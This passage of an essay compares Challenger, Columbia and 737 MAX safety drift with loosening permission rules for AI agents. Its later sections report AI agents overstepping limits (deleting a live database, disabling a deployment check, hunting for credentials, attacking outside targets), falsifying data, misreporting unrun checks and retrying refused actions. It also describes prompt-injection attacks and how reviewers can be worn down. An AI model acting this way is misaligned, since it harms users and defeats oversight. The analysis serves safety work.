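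Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says its staff repeatedly told regulators about it by name and described it as new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that some documents did so. But none of the 88 issue papers the FAA produced to examine difficult certification questions was specifically about MCAS.

### How MCAS grew and the assessment didn't

In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official who didn't know about the redesign agreed. The committee couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

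The redesign also made the four-second assumption more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. If that rate applied to both versions, a single activation would have had the following effect.

| | Limit of 0.6 degrees | Limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the limit | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Movement after 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| Movement after 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

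In the original version, a pilot who took ten seconds to respond instead of four faced no extra stabiliser movement from that activation, but in the new version the delay more than doubled the movement. The table doesn't measure danger, because the effect of each degree depends on the aircraft's speed, and MCAS could activate again after the pilot corrected it, as it did more than 20 times on the flight that crashed in Indonesia.

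An internal Boeing document recorded the new limit on the day the leaders approved it. But according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing didn't update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed role. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, which omitted important assumptions and came too late to influence the design. Boeing had also adapted many documents from the previous 737, which left the description of MCAS scattered among them.

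Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. That may well be true, but people who hear that a function has changed don't necessarily reconsider its rating. The FAA initially kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, when it also rejected the current draft as needing corrections. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

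In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also held FAA authority asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS working against attempts to trim the aircraft. Staff discussed both problems and decided that a faulty sensor didn't justify a redesign. They made a small adjustment for the trim problem and ruled out extra flight tests because the changes were minimal. Boeing later said that its experts had expected pilots to manage repeated MCAS activation with familiar techniques. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the pilots on the accident flights hadn't responded as the hazard assessments assumed.

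The 737 MAX is only partly a case of a good classification becoming outdated, because the original rating was already doubtful and Boeing had an incentive not to draw attention to it. The redesign was an obvious time to reconsider the rating, but the FAA's rule for modified designs required Boeing to reassess only the parts that changed and those directly affected. The panel found this adequate for separate changes but not for their cumulative effects. It thinks closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though it made that judgment after the accidents.

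### Old permissions and new models

An allow rule names a command but not the model that may use it. When a vendor replaces an agent's model, the new model usually has every permission that people granted to the old one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise developers to evaluate agents under changes in model, tools and access, but they don't specifically say that operators should review existing permissions when the model changes.

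A more capable model may be safer per action and still cause more accidents because it takes more actions. Suppose the old model deletes 20 folders a week and 1% of the deletions are mistakes, or one mistake every five weeks. If its successor is wrong in 0.5% of deletions but can take on enough work to delete 100 folders a week, it makes a mistake every two weeks. These numbers are invented, but vendors do promote new models partly on their ability to handle longer tasks.

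A mistake can also do more damage as models become more capable. A rule that allows every `python` command permits any program the model can write. An early model might have used it to rename some files, while a later one could reorganise an entire archive. As with MCAS, the description of the permission stays the same while its reach grows. The reach of a rule for one exact command, such as listing a folder, grows much less.

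An upgrade can be a reason to loosen the rules as well as tighten them, because the new model might be reliable enough to make some permission prompts unnecessary. Some of OpenAI's recent models were more likely than the previous release to exceed the user's intent, and others were less likely. Operators can't reconsider every permission at each release, so it makes sense to start with rules for `python` and other programs that run arbitrary code.

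### Approvals checked only once

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that uses an agent to handle purchasing. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, which lets them change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

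At least two judgments have become outdated in this example. The organisation considered the tool low-risk, which was perhaps correct for the tool alone, but the tool now provides a way into the financial systems. The agent's access has also become more valuable to an attacker because other agents rely on it. Neither change required anyone to grant a new permission.

In the agencies' customer-support example, an agent fails in a similar way by continuing to use an authorisation from start-up. The attacker also moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation hasn't separated its agents properly. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request, issuing credentials for powerful actions only when needed, and withdrawing extra rights as soon as a subtask ends.

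Checking every request would catch an agent using a permission that someone has since withdrawn, but it wouldn't catch the problem with the `old-exports` rule, because that rule still exists and produces the same result each time. To catch that, the software would have to check whether the reason for the rule still holds, for example by confirming that the folder contains only files the test script created.

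### Harmless tools in dangerous combinations

A tool can also become dangerous when the user connects another one. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Language models can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's, so text planted in a web page or an email can make an agent with all three find private information and send it to the attacker.

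A post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes an attack that researchers demonstrated. They put malicious instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event, which an agent read through a calendar tool. The agent also had a tool for running code on the user's machine. Reading a calendar seems harmless, and a user might have approved the calendar tool long before adding the one that runs code.

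Sometimes an attacker needs only two of an agent's tools to steal private data. `search_emails` gives the agent private data but also exposes the agent to untrusted content, since anyone can send the user an email. A tool that fetches web pages can send data out, because the agent can include stolen text in the address it requests. Developers could honestly mark both tools as read-only, and a host that skips prompts for read-only tools would then let the attack run without asking the user.

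So no label on `search_emails` can establish whether it is safe. The Model Context Protocol post argues that the risk depends on the session, meaning all the tools the agent can use together. One suggested remedy is for the host to track what has happened in the session. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the host would either block any action that could send data out or ask the user to approve it. When the post was published, five proposals for new or related labels were open, and some of them would give hosts the information to do this.

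However, much ordinary work combines the same three things. An assistant that reads a customer's email, looks up their account and writes a reply has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A host that asked about every such reply would soon bring back the fatigue that makes prompts ineffective. It could instead ask only when the recipient is new or the message contains data from an unexpected source. If an operator knows that an agent never needs to contact outsiders, blocking its network access is better.

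### Whether periodic review would help

The obvious remedy for outdated rules is to review them regularly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend regular audits for drift in identities and privileges, and periodic comparisons between the register of approved agents and the agents that are running. The comparison needs little judgment, because something is wrong if a running agent isn't on the register.

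Reviewing the rules themselves is harder because the reviewer often doesn't know why a rule exists. Removing a rule that someone still needs may stop their work, and they will complain, whereas keeping an unnecessary one usually has no visible effect. A reviewer who has an afternoon to check 200 unexplained rules will probably keep nearly all of them, for much the same reasons that users approve permission prompts.

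Wool faced this problem as an outside auditor who didn't know the companies' policies. Web traffic has to reach a company's web servers, for example, but the rules didn't reveal which machines those were. Wool therefore counted an error only if web traffic could reach more than 256 addresses, since few networks have that many web servers. An outsider can find glaring mistakes this way but would miss a rule that exposes one wrong machine.

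The 737 MAX shows that expert reviewers can have the same difficulty. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed its certification of MCAS. It concluded that an independent reviewer couldn't have fully understood the function from the safety assessment alone, according to a government audit that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes. Yet a draft of the FAA's review found no rule violations. Another review of the same documents before the crash might have approved them again.

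This objection is strongest for rules that look reasonable. A reviewer can see that a rule allowing every `python` command is too broad without knowing its history. But a rule allowing `rm -r old-exports` looks narrow and sensible, and only someone who knows what was in the folder would realise it has become dangerous. Periodic review should therefore catch overly broad rules better than outdated ones.

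Recording the reason for each rule would help with the outdated ones. The user could have noted that `old-exports` held only test output and that nobody else saved files there. A later reviewer could check both facts in a minute, and a program could check the second. The record also has to reach the reviewer. Boeing wrote down its assumptions about pilots' reactions, but in documents that the FAA didn't receive.

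Rules are also safer to remove from a coding agent than from a firewall. Removing a firewall rule can cut off a service customers rely on, but removing an agent's allow rule usually just brings back a prompt. If the user still needs the rule, they can approve the command and save it again. A reviewer who doesn't know why an allow rule exists can therefore delete it with little risk, except in automated runs where nobody is there to answer the prompt.

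Reviews that follow a calendar can come too late. If circumstances change at a random point between annual reviews, the rule stays wrong for six months on average, even if the next reviewer notices. The client reports in the shared folder could be lost on the first day the rule is wrong. A review triggered by a relevant change, such as a change to the agent's model, its tools or who can write to a folder, would happen much sooner. For `old-exports`, though, the relevant change was a colleague saving a file, which nobody would think to report as a change to an agent's permissions.

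## When loosening a rule is learning and when it is normalization of deviance

A review can also show that a rule has become too strict. If an agent has deleted hundreds of folders without harm, its user may reasonably decide to stop checking each deletion. NASA reasoned similarly about faults in the space shuttle, and it lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with a crew of seven.

In both cases, NASA had known about the fault for years and kept flying because nothing terrible had happened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger records, called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because no disaster has followed. The people involved can feel that they are learning from experience.

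### How each step seems reasonable

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes normalization of deviance among the engineers and managers responsible for the shuttle's booster rockets. After a flight, they found damage that the design should have prevented. They first treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it and decided it was acceptable. That decision became the precedent for the next one. Each decision seemed correct and unremarkable by itself, and they saw only in hindsight that every step had gone in the same direction.

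Small steps of this kind can add up quickly. If each review raises the limit on acceptable damage by 10%, the limit after ten reviews is 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though nobody approved a large change.

The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Vaughan calls some of them mixed, because undamaged flights followed damaged ones and suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Others were weak. The worst damage up to January 1985 came after three exceptionally cold nights, which the engineers didn't expect to happen again. By the middle of that year the damage had become routine. The engineers had predicted it, so each new case seemed to confirm that they understood the problem.

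Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the official investigation had left the impression of "amoral, calculating managers". In the archives, however, Vaughan found that the contractor's engineers who argued against the last launch had recommended flying on earlier missions despite the damage. She concluded that managers had followed every launch decision rule, and that the disaster came from conformity. One NASA norm even made caution harder by requiring quantitative proof for any recommendation, including one not to launch, so a well-founded worry about cold weather wasn't enough.

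### How NASA classified Challenger's O-rings

A joint in one of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters failed. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster in segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces how NASA rated this joint over the years.

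NASA gave each component a criticality rating. According to the Rogers Commission, Criticality 1 meant that the failure of one component would destroy the shuttle or kill people. Criticality 1R meant that this could happen only if a backup failed too. NASA could fly with a Criticality 1 component only with an approved waiver.

In November 1980, NASA rated the joint 1R, although it already had evidence against that rating. Tests in 1977 had shown that the joint opened under pressure when it should have tightened, and a NASA engineer had called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. In the entry assigning the rating, NASA acknowledged that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum.

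After more tests, NASA changed the rating to the stricter Criticality 1 in December 1982. But it approved a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch, so the shuttle kept flying with the same joint design. Thiokol justified keeping the design partly by the good record of the Titan III rocket, which had a similar joint with a single O-ring. Unlike the shuttle's O-ring, though, Titan's wasn't meant to take most of the pressure, because its joints also had tightly fitting insulation. Some managers still believed that the backup O-ring would work in nearly all cases, and several documents still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

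Meanwhile, the amount of damage that counted as acceptable grew. The designers had expected that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. In November 1981, the second flight came back with 0.053 inches burned off one of them, and nobody mentioned it in the review before the next flight. When more erosion appeared in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that it could never exceed 0.090 inches and showed in laboratory tests that an O-ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% as a reason to keep flying.

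On a flight in April 1985, the damage went far past the limit. The main O-ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the gas damaged the backup too. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to prevent flights until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it wouldn't recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Rogers Commission that the constraint meant checking at each flight review that the latest damage was within past experience. By that standard, worse damage on one flight raised the amount that was acceptable on the next.

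The constraint also applied to the nozzle joint, but Challenger failed at a field joint, which connected two booster segments. The astronaut Sally Ride, who served on the Rogers Commission, pointed out that if the nozzle damage had disproved the calculated limit there, the limit for the field joints was suspect too.

In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, even though engineers were still looking for a solution. Asked why, a Thiokol engineer answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that NASA had rejected the request but that staff had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. They did so five days before Challenger's launch, so the constraint didn't come up as an open problem at the final reviews.

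This history conflicts on one point with Vaughan's conclusion that managers followed the rules. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one. Vaughan is probably right that nobody thought they were gambling with the crew's lives. But a senior manager who saw six waivers in a row might have asked what the constraint was for.

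### How falling foam became a maintenance matter

NASA's original requirements prohibited the shuttle's external fuel tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. Columbia's first flight in 1981 violated them. NASA had to replace more than 300 of the shuttle's heat-shield tiles, and engineers said they would have struggled to approve the launch if they had known what would happen. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), photographs show insulating foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures exist.

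NASA had several labels for such problems. An "in-flight anomaly" was one that a specific part of NASA had to resolve, or prove harmless, before the next launch. "In-family" meant staff had seen the problem before and understood it. An "accepted risk" was a known threat NASA couldn't eliminate but thought unlikely to recur, and "no safety-of-flight issue" meant there was no threat. The most important losses came from the bipod ramp, a piece of foam where the tank connects to the shuttle.

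| Flight | What happened | How NASA classified it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | First known loss of bipod foam | In-flight anomaly, closed after repairs to the shuttle but not to the cause |
| June 1992 | Third known loss, with the largest area of tile damage so far | "Accepted flight risk" in one office, not a safety issue in another |
| April 1993 | Foam from elsewhere on the tank damaged a large area of tiles | "In-family" |
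| October 2002 | Bipod foam hit a booster | Not an anomaly, only an "action" to find the cause |
| January 2003 | Bipod foam hit Columbia's left wing | A "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair between flights |

None of the milder labels fit well. Foam loss happened too often to be called unlikely to recur, and NASA didn't understand the cause well enough to rule out a threat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA reconsidered its hazard analyses when it changed a design or replaced a component, but had no process for reconsidering them after an anomaly. The Board also found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to provide it.

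In October 2002, managers approved the next flight partly because foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. The presentation also wrongly stated that the ramp's design hadn't changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 1% chance that the same area would shed foam again. The estimate left out three earlier losses and gave equal weight to the right-hand ramp, where no one had ever seen foam come off. The investigators put the true rate of loss at about 10% of flights.

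NASA's deadline for finding the cause fell after the next launch, and NASA then postponed it until after Columbia's flight as well. When foam hit Columbia, worried engineers asked for satellite images of the wing. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts that managers refused because they had already concluded that any repairs could wait until after landing. In a meeting transcript published in Motherboard's *How Mistakes Were Made*, the manager Linda Ham calls the strike "more of a turn around issue" and compares it to strikes on other flights. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart.

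### What a clean record can show

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. The shuttle flew with damaged O-rings, nothing happened, and people concluded that the next flight was less risky.

It is possible to calculate how much a clean record rules out. Suppose every action has the same chance p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n actions is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

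(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution for large n is roughly:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 harmless commands, the harm rate could therefore be as high as 1%. An agent that runs 100 commands a day would reach 300 in three days, and at a 1% rate it would cause an average of one harm a day. The true rate is probably lower, but 300 commands are too few to establish that.

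Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which is consistent with a loss rate of up to about 12%. The 112 flights in the October 2002 argument lower that bound to 2.7%. But most of those flights weren't known to have lost a large piece of bipod foam, so they provided no evidence about its danger. NASA's presentation counted three that had. With only three trials, the upper bound from the exact formula is a 63% chance of disaster each time a large piece comes off. Users can make the same mistake with agents if they treat 300 harmless commands as evidence that deletions are safe when only three of the commands were deletions.

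The bound also indicates how long a clean record must be before it justifies removing a prompt. Under the rule p × H × d > c, a prompt stops being worthwhile when p falls below c/(H × d). To show this from a clean record alone, someone would need about this many harmless actions:

n ≈ 3 × H × d / c

With a 90% detection rate and a one-minute prompt, that is 27 deletions in the scratch directory, where ten minutes of work is at risk, and about 6,500 on the shared drive, where 40 hours is at risk.

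### Counting near misses

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so people can learn from them sooner, but only if someone counts them. NASA overlooked two losses of bipod foam, in 1992 and 1994, until the Columbia investigators asked it to review its photographs. NASA had pictures clear enough to show a loss on the left side for only 72 of 113 missions.

If people notice only a fraction f of harms, the upper bound rises to 3/(f × n). A user who would notice one wrongly deleted file in five, and who has seen no harm from 300 deletions, can conclude only that the harm rate is below 5%.

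The uneventful cases matter too. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found field-joint damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The joint was at 31°F when Challenger launched.

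People may draw the wrong lesson even from a near miss that everyone notices. In 1988, debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, exposing its skin to the heat of re-entry. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the commander thought the heat might have burned through without it. NASA traced the debris to a coating on a booster, switched to a better one and closed the matter, although its investigators had also recommended looking for ways to eliminate debris in general. Similarly, if an agent deletes the wrong folder and the user restores it from a backup, the user could take this as proof that the backup works. But whoever decides whether the agent still needs an approval prompt should also count the deletion as a failure.

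### Rehberger's warning and the case for updating

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes from the security researcher Johann Rehberger's December 2025 argument that the AI industry is repeating NASA's pattern. He says companies treat language models' output as reliable, although models don't consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker has planted text in what they read. The companies still let this output trigger consequential actions. Because most of these actions go well, the companies gradually relax or drop human oversight. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

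This argument is stronger for AI than for foam because AI has attackers. The 3/n bound assumes that the chance of harm stays the same, but attackers look for weak points and repeat whatever works. A product that few people have tried to attack will have a clean record for that reason alone.

Some of what Rehberger describes doesn't quite fit Vaughan's pattern, however. NASA had a written standard and knew that the shuttle didn't meet it. Many companies have probably never decided how reliable a model must be before it may send an email, so they have no standard to depart from. This could be worse, since nobody has to sign a waiver.

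Willison worries that nobody will care until an attack does enough harm to make headlines. *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025) likewise argues that industries tend to resist safety reforms until a disaster, but that the AI industry still has time to act first.

The opposite mistake is to ignore experience. The shuttle was new and reusable, and its engineers expected it to return from every flight with some damage. If NASA had grounded the fleet over each unexpected mark, it could hardly have flown at all. A user who still approves `npm test` by hand after a thousand harmless runs gains almost nothing, and loses time and attention that a riskier command might need.

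A clean record should therefore change people's estimates, though not always their rules. Suppose an operator initially thinks that 1% of an agent's deletions are harmful, and gives this guess as much weight as 100 observed deletions. After 300 harmless deletions, the estimate falls to 1 in 400, or 0.25%. In the scratch directory, the prompt wasn't worth showing even at 1%. On the shared drive, each minute the user spends carefully reading the prompt would still save more than five minutes of expected loss.

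### Auto mode from preview to default

Anthropic's decision to make auto mode, with its reviewer model, the default in Claude Code is a well-documented case of loosening a rule.

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an opt-in research preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing practice of asking before every file edit and shell command "a safe default". It warned that the reviewer might allow some risky actions, for example when the user's intent was unclear, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

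On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had pinned another default kept it. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans.

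Anthropic supported the August change with tests of whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Anthropic and outside companies attacked the system, and Anthropic also graded real sessions and ran the experiment with 1,053 testers. Auto mode could have failed these tests, and some exposed weaknesses that Anthropic then reduced. NASA's argument in October 2002, by contrast, relied mainly on nothing bad having happened so far.

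The 3/n bound also applies to one of the best results, in which Trajectory Labs' prompt injections never succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 runs (72 scenarios, ten times each) were independent, the success rate could be up to 0.4%. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the number of independent trials is closer to 72, and the bound is about 4%. Trajectory Labs also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who studied the current system might do better.

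In March, Anthropic described manual approval as safe, but by August it was comparing auto mode with users who often approved prompts by reflex. It also replaced its advice about isolated environments with a narrower recommendation that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Comparing auto mode with what users actually do is reasonable, because a check that people don't perform doesn't protect them. But if users pay less attention every year, each replacement will have an easier test to pass, much as each damaged O-ring made the next one look normal. A fixed limit on how often the agent may cause serious unrequested harm wouldn't depend on how attentive users are.

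The October extension has less published evidence behind it. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but that the data in its announcement are specific to Claude Code.

Some of the coding evidence probably applies outside coding. The prompt injection tests included browser tasks and harms such as financial fraud, though they used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built rather than Anthropic's own. Other evidence is less relevant, because the extra context Anthropic gave the reviewer about code repositories doesn't help it judge an email to a client, and because programmers can undo many mistakes through version control. The reviewer may work just as well outside coding, but an experiment with shell commands can't establish that.

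Anthropic didn't say what result would make it reverse either step. Its August comparison implies that auto mode would have stayed optional if it had done worse than manual approval, but Anthropic announced no similar test for the period afterwards. It could have based one on its own finding that, in the flagged sessions it graded, serious unrequested harm was less than half as common with auto mode as with manual approval. If the auto mode rate rose towards the manual rate once auto mode reached people who hadn't chosen it, Anthropic would have a reason to reconsider. The customers who still had to opt in could have served as a rough comparison group.

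### Telling a tested change from drift

To tell whether a loosened rule was a tested change or drift, it is more useful to ask what the evidence was and whether it could have changed the decision than to check for paperwork. NASA held reviews at several levels and recorded many of its decisions, and it still lost Challenger and Columbia.

| Question | O-rings | Foam | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto mode in other apps |
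|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people judge the change against a fixed standard? | No, against earlier damage | No, against earlier flights | No, against what users do now | None published |
| Could the tests have given a bad result? | Yes in the laboratory, but NASA also relied on safe returns | Hardly, since the main argument was past success | Yes | No results published |
| Did the evidence cover the conditions of use? | No, Challenger's launch was far colder | No, few flights had lost large pieces | Mostly | Only in part |
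| Had anyone said what would stop or reverse the change? | Yes, through the launch constraint | Yes, through the rule on anomalies | No | No |

By these criteria, the August change was mainly a tested reclassification, though it had a weak standard of comparison and no stated way to reverse it. The October change looks more like drift, because Anthropic extended a rule beyond the setting for which it had published evidence. Results from the other apps could still justify the extension.

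The last row makes NASA look better than it should. Mulloy could waive the launch constraint he had imposed. A separate rule required NASA to deal with each anomaly before the next launch, but in 2002 managers avoided it by calling the foam loss something else. A condition for reversing a change offers little protection if the people who want to go ahead can waive it or rename the problem.

Small changes need much less evidence. A user can reasonably stop checking deletions in the scratch directory after a few dozen harmless ones, because a mistake would waste only ten minutes. On the shared drive, hardly anyone will see 6,500 harmless deletions, so a clean record is unlikely to be long enough to justify removing the prompt. A better reason would be a backup from which someone has already restored the client reports, because it would reduce the harm if a deletion turned out to be a mistake.

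## Whether the agent itself can shift the line

Users, operators and vendors loosen most rules, but the agent can weaken them too. It can send so many approval requests that the user stops reading them, describe an action as milder than it is, or act on permission that nobody gave. It can also change its own permission settings, which matters most for drift because the change can outlast the session.

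### Why training can favour going around a boundary

The agent doesn't need a hidden goal to do any of this. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If finishing the task earns most of the score, an agent that finds another way in after an access error scores much higher than one that stops.

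A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose a finished task scores 1 and stopping to ask the user scores v. Going around the boundary finishes the task with probability s. The grader notices the breach with probability g and then deducts a penalty L. On average, training favours going around the boundary when:

s − g × L > v

If s is 60% and v is 0.2, stopping scores better only when the expected penalty exceeds 0.4. The penalty itself must then be above 0.8 if the grader notices half of all breaches, and above 4, or four times the reward for finishing, if it notices a tenth. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives "more careful and consistent grading" as one reason why GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits more often than earlier models. In this model, such grading would mean a higher g.

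With a large penalty, the agent may also learn to give up at ordinary errors it could properly fix. Vendors want some persistence. When OpenAI's reviewer model refuses an action, Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time, according to Trębacz and colleagues. But persistence can also lead an agent to retry the refused action in another form.

Anthropic lists four possible causes of a dangerous action: eagerness to finish the task, an honest mistake about what the action will affect, instructions planted by an attacker, and a goal of the agent's own. When it introduced auto mode, the company said it didn't see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's safety tests, attributes such actions mostly to eagerness combined with a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

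But the system card also reports behavior that eagerness doesn't obviously explain. Apollo Research gave models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000.

### Requests that wear the user down

An agent can unintentionally exhaust a user by splitting its work into many commands that each need approval. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, so how an agent divides its work may affect how well the user checks its later actions.

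Retrying after a refusal puts more direct pressure on whoever decides. If a reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous action with probability m, and judges each attempt independently, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is:

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

At auto mode's 17% miss rate, an agent that makes three independent attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer tends to give the same answer to similar requests. Even so, the added risk from repeated attempts helps explain why vendors limit the number of denials.

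OpenAI tested how often its models retry refused actions. Each simulated office task began just after Auto-review had refused an action and told the agent to avoid similar ones. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by trying a similar action. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra did neither. OpenAI built this test after it had finished training Astra, so the model wasn't trained on it.

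When an agent retries an action and the user refuses again, the action's classification doesn't change. The retries contribute to drift if a user who has said no three times saves a rule allowing the action so that the agent stops asking.

### Requests that sound milder than the action

An agent often writes a description to go with its command. It might describe `rm -r old-exports` as "remove stale test output", which would be accurate in the scratch directory but badly wrong on the shared drive. This could be an honest mistake, since the agent may have looked only at the folder's name.

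Anthropic's reviewer model did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the tool results, which suggests that an agent's words can affect approval. But persuasion may explain only part of the difference, because Anthropic added both kinds of text together and suspects that the transcript was also easier to read without them.

That result also concerns a model's judgment, not a person's. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did approve fewer unsafe requests when the prompt explained more, so the way a prompt presents an action affects people's decisions too. But the researchers made sure the fuller prompts were accurate, so the study doesn't show how many more deletions people would approve if the agent called them tidying up. Until someone measures that, it seems safer for ordinary software to produce the description, for example by listing the files a command would delete.

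Users also rely on what the agent reports after it acts, and they approve the next action more easily if the report describes smooth progress. In coding tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, for instance by claiming to have run checks that it hadn't. The improvement hasn't fully lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models, released in November, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

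### Acting on permission that nobody gave

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour and has published examples adapted from it. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of changes to a project). The agent deleted the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit a login error and, without asking, searched settings and configuration files for other credentials. When a deployment failed a preliminary check, an agent retried the deployment with the check turned off.

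Customers have had similar incidents. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted a live database even though he had told it to make no further changes. Replit apologised and began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant in Australia had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) cites the case as an example of the risk that an agent will achieve a goal in a way its user didn't intend. It advises people to keep approving agents' actions themselves, especially where other customers or outside services are involved.

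These cases involve different failures of classification.

| What the agent did | What was wrong with the label |
|---|---|
| Deleted branches on the shared server | Missing, because the request didn't say whether it covered shared branches |
| Searched for other credentials | Wrong, if the operator treated every file search as harmless because it changes nothing |
| Skipped the check before a deployment | Ignored |
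| Deleted Lemkin's live database | Ignored, because the freeze existed only as an instruction |
| Booked gym classes too far ahead | Ignored, and the booking system evidently didn't enforce it |
| Removed a customer from the waiting list | Missing |

Missing labels matter because agents and their reviewers can interpret a user's silence in opposite ways. OpenAI found that its models sometimes take silence as permission. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who types a short request may not have thought about permission at all.

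Stating a limit explicitly can make an agent much less likely to cross it. In tests reported in OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so the rates could differ on real systems.

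The institute also saw Astra act as if it had permission that no one had given. The model often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), and in some cases its reasoning showed that it knew they were automated.

OpenAI tested explicit limits in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project management software. Some runs included its confirmation policy, which requires the model to get the user's approval before certain actions, such as making a purchase. The table gives the share of runs with each kind of bad outcome.

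| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
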